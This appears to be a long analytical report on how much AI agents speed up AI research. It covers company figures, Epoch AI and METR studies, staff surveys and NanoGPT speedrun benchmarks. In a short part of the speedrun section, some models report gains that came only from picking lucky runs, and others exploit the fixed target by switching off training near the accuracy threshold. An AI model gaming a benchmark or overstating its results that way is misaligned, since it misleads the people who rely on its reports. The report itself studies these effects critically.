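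Across OpenAI's research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the August figure at 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, summed over all the agents and subagents running at the same time. This does not amount to three extra researchers for each person, because running time has no fixed relation to the human work it replaces. An agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a researcher a day, or spend all night on a bug that a researcher would have spotted at once.

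OpenAI's count of experiments measures research more directly. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise correlates with the adoption of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025. More chips would let people run more experiments even if they set up each one by hand, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects. The count also doesn't measure how valuable each experiment is. The security restrictions on Astra also came in August, so researchers evidently ran a record number of experiments per person while doing less reinforcement learning on their strongest models.

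Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, those questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. This may be the most persuasive of OpenAI's figures, because asking fewer questions doesn't make anyone look more productive. Agents' output on technical help grew notably between January and August, which suggests that researchers still have problems and take them elsewhere, though better infrastructure might also have reduced the number of requests. A question that goes to an agent no longer interrupts a colleague, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saves.

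### An outside estimate from OpenAI's public code

The code for Codex is public, unlike most of these companies' code, and Epoch AI used it to estimate how much Codex's engineers get done in a day. It took 7,524 merged pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes that were accepted into the project. It then asked three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make the same changes without AI. For each pull request, Epoch AI used the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days on which the author had saved work on it, then added up each person's total per day. The results cover 41 core contributors, who have official permission to edit the project.

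| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

A contributor-day in the last column contains more work than a skilled engineer could do unaided in 24 hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days reached that level, up from 2% a year earlier, though the earlier figure represents only two of 101 days. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline because the sample is larger, and about 1% of its 1,000 days reached that level. Nearly all of the rise came in 2026, when Anthropic's line count also rose fastest. Even then, three-quarters of contributor-days contained work that would have taken a skilled engineer less than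 12 hours unaided.

Epoch AI regards these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Suppose an agent helps an engineer build a feature in two hours that would take 30 by hand. The estimate implies a saving of 28 hours. But without the agent, the engineer might have built a simpler version in four hours, so the agent saved two hours and gave users a somewhat better feature. Or the engineer might have left the feature out. Then the agent saved no time, and the gain is the feature's value minus the two hours spent building it. The larger the job an agent makes possible, the less likely it is that anyone would have done it by hand, so the estimates for days above 24 hours are probably the most exaggerated.

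The hour estimates are rough. The three models ranked the pull requests by size in much the same order, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates are twice the true time, a "24-hour" day holds 12 hours of work. A constant error would affect the level much more than the trend. The division into days is also uncertain, because Epoch AI infers it from timestamps. An engineer who works on a change for four days and saves it only on the last would seem to have done all the work that day. Epoch AI has no independent record to check this against.

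These 41 people also build a coding agent for a living, so they probably use agents more, and more skilfully, than the average AI researcher. The code they write is for a product, so the study is better evidence about how fast OpenAI can improve its tools than about how fast it can find better ways to train models.

### Contributions to particular systems

One advantage of individual cases over counts is that they show what was fixed or improved. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in its API, the interface through which other programs call a model, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. No one would have assigned a person to it for that long, and Anthropic itself presents the project as the kind of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Like Epoch AI's hours,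 the four years are an upper bound. A more reliable API also probably helps customers more than it helps research.

Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs bears more directly on research. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, while Anthropic would have expected the work to take two to three days. The upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of jobs, so the time saved may have been worth far more than two days of one engineer's work. Anthropic doesn't estimate that wider effect.

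Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before staff merge it. The company ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The result is useful because people had missed those bugs, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms engineers would have had to read to find them.

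The clearest measurement comes from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind applied it to a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) that multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reduced the time such optimisation takes from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

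This is a small example of the feedback loop, since Gemini models helped make later Gemini models cheaper to train. One per cent of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, but it is small next to what researchers achieve in a year. To make training compute three times as effective, a company would need about 110 separate improvements of that size. AlphaEvolve also had an ideal problem, because a computer can check within moments whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. Most ideas for better training can't be tested so quickly.

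Google DeepMind has since gone further, though it has disclosed less. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, said on the company's podcast that agents now control part of the lab's compute and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets. If so, they have taken over some of the choices that people at OpenAI still make. The lab hasn't said how much compute the agents control or which experiments they run, so their work could be anything from a side project to a large part of the research.

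Kavukcuoglu also names recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) connects it to the company's faster launches. He uses the term loosely to mean AI helping scientists build its successors, and says full recursive self-improvement is still far away. Faster launches alone wouldn't prove faster progress, because a company can release models more often by dividing the same improvement into smaller steps.

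### The missing comparison

By 2026, agents clearly wrote most of the code at Anthropic and did a good deal of the debugging at OpenAI. It is much harder to infer the value of the research from this, because the companies compare 2026 with earlier years, and other things, especially compute, also changed over that time. OpenAI says that data on the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret. It thinks that measures such as how often agents succeed at researchers' tasks could be more useful, though they are complex to develop and check.

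A more useful record would list the improvements used in a final training run and who or what proposed, built and tested each one. Companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not settle the question.

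Companies also have reasons to publish large numbers. Anthropic released its account about a week after filing confidentially for a public share sale, and Nolan reports that some observers suspected an attempt to create hype. Redwood Research suggests trusting precise figures in formal company documents more than executives' offhand remarks, which seems sensible. By that standard, the 80% and the eightfold rise deserve more trust as counts than anything Amodei told Benioff, because Anthropic published them in writing and at least partly explained how it got them.

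Even careful counting cannot show what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. The most direct way to find out is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. This has become difficult because many developers no longer agree to work without it.

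## What controlled trials and surveys of developers show

METR has run two such trials. In the first, between February and June 2025, it paid 16 experienced open-source developers to work on projects they knew well. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Because the same people worked with and without AI over the same months, extra chips or new colleagues could not explain any difference between the two, as they might in a company's own records.

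### The slowdown of early 2025

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that the developers worked on 246 tasks with Cursor, a coding agent built into a code editor. When they could use AI, their tasks took 19% longer. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore fair evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

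The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. METR knows of no other study that compared developers' beliefs with field experiment measurements of the same quantity for the same people.

Earlier trials had mostly found gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one in which programmers finished a set task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, and field experiments in which output rose by 26%, with larger gains for developers who had joined their company recently. METR's participants already knew their projects well. AI can save a newcomer much of the time it takes to work out where things are, but someone who has maintained a project for years already knows which lines to change and still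 has to read what the AI wrote. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that METR attributes the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. Waiting may have added to it, since a developer who turns to something else while the AI works can easily come back late. The hourly pay is a less likely cause, because participants had the same weak reason to hurry whether or not they could use AI.

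Like the developers in the trial, staff at AI companies know their own code well, which is the best reason to take the result seriously for AI research. Most of the differences between the two settings suggest that agents would help more in AI research. A change to a mature open-source project has to satisfy its maintainers, while a researcher may write a script for one experiment and never open it again. Staff at AI companies also use agents all day and sometimes get new models before the public does. The trial could not measure the benefit of work that nobody would have attempted by hand. The 19% figure applies to experts using early 2025 tools. The developers' error in judging their own performance is probably more likely to persist, since it depends on people as well as on models.

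### Why the second trial broke down

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Some of the projects were newer and less mature than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
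|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

Recruitment was the first problem. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, which meant giving up little in early 2025. By the autumn, a growing share of developers refused, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they could choose themselves. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate probably also put some people off. But the developers most reluctant to give up their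 agents probably also gained the most from them.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and that AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. With AI, all ten take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds the three that AI helps most from the trial, METR will find a saving of only 10%, however carefully it measures the other seven.

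Random assignment cannot correct for this, because developers choose their tasks beforehand. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were mostly slow ones, the average time measured for work without AI was too low.

When developers ran several agents at once, it was also unclear how long each task took. Suppose a developer gives an agent a bug to fix, spends an hour on something unrelated, and then checks the result. The agent looks slow if the whole hour is counted, but if only the few minutes of instructions and checking are counted, the fix seems to have taken almost no time. It would make more sense to compare everything the developer finished that day with what they would have finished without agents, but a trial that times single tasks doesn't measure that. METR considers these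 timing errors less serious than the missing people and tasks, except for developers who run several agents at once.

Even when developers finished a task and timed it correctly, comparing times with and without AI could be misleading. Some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they chose to write. In those cases, the difference in time partly reflects a difference in the work.

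METR notes that selection affected a minority of developers and of tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of agents, who most closely resemble staff at AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration", which is a firmer claim than the numbers support. The original account calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase and relies partly on conversations with participants.

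METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back their best tasks, but even fewer would volunteer, since they might lose their agents for the entire study. METR has also considered shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which the researchers set the tasks.

### Later evidence

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in which the researchers did set the tasks. Participants, working either alone or with an agent, had to rerun the code behind 20 published papers in machine learning and social science and check that it gave the published results. The agent cut the time by more than half. Everyone with an agent finished, but a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before they were done. The trial could count at most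 three hours for them, so the true effect is probably larger.

This is real research work, since a team that wants to build on a published method usually has to get the code running first. It also suits agents unusually well, because the code is unfamiliar to the person and the right answer is known in advance. Agents working alone could already complete over 90% of similar tasks on a benchmark, yet people with agents were only about twice as fast as people without them. Some of the remaining time presumably went on giving instructions, checking results and waiting for programs to run.

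The largest recent study of agents at work did not randomly assign engineers to use them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to late April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who took up either tool merged an estimated 24% or so more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months, so it wasn't just early enthusiasm. These engineers already had older forms of Copilot, including one with an agent mode, so the 24% is the gain from adding newer agents to existing AI tools. The gain over having no AI could be larger.

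But the engineers who adopted the tools already differed from those who didn't. Those who had opened at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had opened none. The odds more than tripled when over a quarter of an engineer's colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. A busy engineer on an enthusiastic team might have merged more code that spring anyway, so the 24% estimate is reliable only to the extent that the study adjusted for these differences. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that merged pull requests vary in size and value.

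The wider literature is also inconclusive. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found that studies of coding assistants used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a single study typically used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support one simple answer for every setting. Many results may appear to conflict because the studies measured different things.

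### Value uplift and speed uplift

Both of METR's trials measured how long tasks take. A company that wants better models cares more about the value of what its researchers produce in a week. That value can rise by more or less than the time savings suggest, because people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks faster.

In a note on this problem, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day.

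Repeating the old day's work with AI would take six hours instead of eight, so the speed uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. Doing the new day's work without AI would take twelve hours, so the speed uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. Value uplift depends on how useful extra pull requests are without extra documents. For the example, METR assumes that a day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

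The three figures are close because AI only halved the time for one kind of work. In METR's more extreme case, pull requests that took five hours before AI now take one.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The order is the same in both columns, for a general reason. The figure based on old tasks leaves out the benefit of shifting effort towards whatever AI does well. The figure based on new tasks includes work that nobody would have done by hand, which inflates it, as it did Epoch AI's estimates of hours saved. METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation, where the result depends on whether they price the goods people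 used to buy or the goods people buy now.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive this order from a model in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The order holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that they know this, and METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice.

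The distinction also affects cheaper substitutes for trials. METR (2026) tested one on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. These figures measure speed uplift on new tasks, and only on tasks for which people had chosen to use an agent, so value uplift was probably much lower.

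### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both kinds of uplift. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median answer for speed uplift was 3. METR asked about value uplift in three differently worded questions, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. One question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as replacements. A speed uplift of 3 with a value uplift of about 2 is close to the pattern in the right-hand column of the table, but a value uplift of 1.4 fits less well.

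The spread among the three value questions is a reason to treat the answers with caution. METR had designed two of the questions to be nearly equivalent. One asked how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and the other asked what fraction of its value would have remained. People gave noticeably different answers to the two, which suggests they did not have a firm idea of their own uplift.

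METR also had reason to doubt the largest claims. It looked closely at seven people who had put their value uplift at ten or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain, and it was suspicious of two more. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought they increased quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

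METR's own staff reported lower value uplift than any other group. They may do work that AI helps less. METR weakly favors another explanation, that its employees know about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial and correct for it. If so, much of the uplift other groups report may be overestimation that knowing about this gap would reduce.

The sample was not representative. METR recruited respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. People who like AI tools may have been more willing to answer. But respondents had used coding agents for only seven months on average, and many were academics, so the typical researcher at an AI company may gain more than the median respondent.

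Respondents also estimated their past and future uplift, with medians of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. In METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it was helping them. The survey respondents may have made the same mistake about that month, although they were different people with different jobs, and value can rise even when tasks take longer.

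### Anthropic's polls

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people across its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI.

The poll asked about the kinds of projects that people would have been working on anyway. Taken literally, this excludes most Cadillac tasks, so the answer should be close to the speed uplift on old tasks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think instead about the work they do now, which pushes their estimates up. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do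 their core work several times faster.

Redwood Research complained in April that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the question had been. "Four times as productive" might mean that everyone in effect works four times faster, that the company in effect has four times as many employees, or only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI (a speedup on new tasks). Redwood believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought in detail about the gain in working speed would put it closer to 1.5 times than to 4. It would rather hear from a few people who understand these differences than from a representative sample of people who don't.

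By November the reported figure had tripled. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12 with the company's internal models. Her own estimate, which she worked out from the pace of AI progress, is about 10. The agreement is weak confirmation, because her figure has a wide range and the staff figure comes with no published question, sample or method. The models had improved since March, but some of the rise could also come from work that people took on only because those models made it easy.

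### A survey that may have erred the other way

Self-reports can understate what AI can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults, most of which would make the model look less capable.

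The lowest answer on the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. METR rated this a significant issue because the company was trying to show that the risk was very low. It rated the assumption that people can judge such things at all as equally serious, given the errors developers made in its first trial. Respondents also had to predict what better tools might get out of a model they had not used for long.

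METR considered the survey's wording a smaller problem. Employees read in the survey that it would help decide whether a stricter level of the company's safety policy applied, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Either could have made employees more likely to give a reassuring answer.

But five of the sixteen gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It did not follow up in the same way with people who had given the reassuring answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no", and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also listed the small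 sample as a minor weakness.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but relied on other evidence. The same sixteen people estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30% to 700%. With answers that far apart, the average for such a small group depends heavily on who took part.

### Reconciling the two kinds of evidence

Surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, partly because the surveys are more recent. METR points out that, apart from its own two trials, the most relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later, when agents were much better. A 2026 survey could therefore be accurate and still show larger gains than most of the trials did.

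Misperception accounts for some of the rest, and the first trial's results can be used to correct for it roughly. Developers believed that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 80 minutes with it, when it actually took 119. The true time was about 1.5 times what they believed, or 39 percentage points more as a share of the time without AI. Either correction fits that trial, but the two give very different results when applied to larger claimed speedups.

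| Reported speed uplift | If the true time is 1.5 times the believed time | If the true time is 39 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (METR's survey) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic, March 2026) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 (Anthropic, informal, autumn 2026) | 8.1 | 2.1 |

The right-hand column surely discounts the larger claims too heavily. Under its rule, the real uplift could never exceed about 2.6, however large the reported one, but agents now finish in hours some jobs that would take a person weeks. The middle column may discount claims too little, because a person who runs many agents at once has even less idea how long the work would have taken by hand. Nobody has measured how the error changes as the tools improve.

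The choice of correction matters less for March 2026. Either one reduces Anthropic's figure of four to between 1.6 and 2.7, within the range of about 1.6 to 3 estimated from the company's code volume for the following quarter. By the autumn, the two corrections give 2.1 and 8.1, which are so far apart that a staff estimate is of little use without an independent check.

The tr
ial results need correcting in the opposite direction, by an equally uncertain amount. Doubling the 18% time saving among METR's returning developers, to allow for the people and tasks missing from the trial, would give a speedup of about 1.6 times. That would be close to the lower estimates for Anthropic's staff a few months later, but METR has no data to justify doubling or tripling the saving.

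Better surveys may be easier to get than better trials. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who can compare what many employees deliver. A manager who makes that comparison is less likely to mistake enjoyable coding for productive coding. METR would also like to repeat its own survey inside the major AI companies and with the same people over time, which would show whether those who expected an uplift of 2.5 by March 2027 report it then.

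## How well AI does on AI research tasks in tests

Testing the agents themselves avoids a problem with developer trials, which are hard to run when few developers will work without AI. A typical test gives an agent a research task with a fixed goal, such as making a training program run faster, and another program scores the result automatically. Some tests have a human baseline, the scores that skilled people reached on the same task. A company can repeat such a test on every new model, so it tracks changes in ability more directly than staff surveys do. But a high score doesn't measure how much faster a company's research goes, because researchers also have to decide which goals are worth setting.

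RE-Bench (2024), an early model for these tests, compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks and tracked how their scores rose as they used more time or money. Agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR thinks this still described agents well in mid-2026.

Many tests of this kind have since become too easy for models. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later. Researchers now test newer models on tasks with no maximum score and on problems that people have worked on for years.

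### Speeding up training code

Anthropic tests every model it releases on one such task. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

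This is a huge improvement in eleven months, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person. The human figure covers at most a day's work, and someone with a month would get much further. The starting code also evidently left a lot of room for improvement. A fourfold speed-up equals about 139 successive gains of 1%, so a person who reaches it in four to eight hours averages a 1% gain every few minutes.

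METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with AI agents to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR gave each participant eight hours of active work and randomly assigned them Anthropic's Fable 5 or the company's older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

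This design avoids two problems that weakened METR's trial of late 2025. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But the result measures only the gain from one model to a newer one, on a single task. The gain over having no AI could be much larger.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use the same eight chips and must reach the same accuracy at predicting text, but can change almost everything else about the training. In May 2024 the training took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, making the training about 31 times faster.

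With help from Claude Code, METR classified all 77 records by how deep the idea was and where it came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | A ready-made library for attention, a central step in language models | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | A pattern of connections taken from image models | 3.0 |
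| Invented in the speedrun | Muon, a new method for updating a model during training | 1.6 |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total of 31. Shallow and moderate ideas together account for a factor of about 21, and the deeper ones for only about 1.5. But the deeper ideas matter more outside the contest. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon, while a setting tuned to this one small model may not help anyone else.

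Contributors made the easiest improvements first. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR estimates that all the records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of human work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. The first $50,000 or so of work made training about 15 times faster, and the other $200,000 made it a little more than twice as fast again. By the end of that period, a 1% gain took about 16 hours, compared with a few minutes on Anthropic's starting code. A large speedup on unoptimised code is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do on code that experts have already optimised.

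By April 2026, the contest's official history credited AI agents with four records, each shared with a human. Teams had built all four agents specially for research and optimisation. One agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The improvements were real, but METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention.

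Four records are too few to establish that agents lack deep ideas, though they seem to suggest it. Even if the agents were as inventive as the later contributors in general, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of their four records involved an invention. METR also points out that nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them.

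### Comparing agents with people by cost

METR then ran agents on the speedrun itself. In July 2026 it proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human's progress overtakes an agent's when both spend the same amount.

METR estimated what progress costs when people do the work. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken them about 142 hours for a combined gain of 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the hours behind every record from its code. These estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR scaled them all up and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

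The true number of hours may be much higher. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds almost 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours of direct work that an average record took, according to the interviews.

METR gave six models five days and up to $10,000 each to improve on a training-speed record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed the code again, because they had only picked out lucky runs. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, gains equal to one or two typical human contributions. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4% faster.

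The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, so the horizon alone is unreliable. The speed-up the agent found is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on what people cost. METR's setup was also wasteful. Experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' cost, and a more economical setup would make the agents cheaper, though METR doubts they would find much more.

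### Easy gains, then a stall

METR explains these results by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents quickly pick the low ones, and extra time or extra agents help clear those but don't let them reach higher. People pick more slowly but keep climbing. This would explain why a company can't double its gains by running the same agent twice. It also implies that agents will do well even on code that people have worked on for years, as long as other agents haven't worked on it. The best plan would then be to spend on agents first and on people afterwards. Each new model would bring a burst of improvements, followed by another stall.

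On the speedrun, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. Human contributors more often changed the model's architecture or the system around it. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% from GPT-5.5. Some of the remaining speed-up came from tricks that worked only because the target was fixed, such as switching off part of the training just before the model reached the required accuracy.

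Other ideas were better. GPT-5.5 analyzed its own timing logs and rebuilt the part of the program that feeds text to the chips. The maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch.

However, the newest of these models may have slowed rather than stalled. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending, but with steeply diminishing returns: each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain. The starting code already included some work by agents, which METR says leaves fewer easy gains. Large improvements had also become rare for people by this stage.

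Agents did far better in Anthropic's project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic reports that a group of Claude agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The budgets were comparable, since a week of two researchers' time costs about $12,000 at METR's wage.

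The most likely reason for the difference is that nobody had spent two years on that problem. If so, how useful agents are to AI companies depends on how much of the companies' research resembles a fresh problem rather than a heavily optimised contest. Experts have worked on core training methods for years. But companies also keep building new models, data and tools, and new code has easy improvements that no agent has made yet.

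The expenditure horizon would be undefined if agents kept up with people at every budget, because there would be no crossing point. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D. METR's runs measured only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent may do better than either alone.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses time instead of money. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

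P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, and a sixteenth if k is 0.5. A model with a 50% horizon of a week can therefore still fail at many tasks that take a person an hour.

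Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year after that. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

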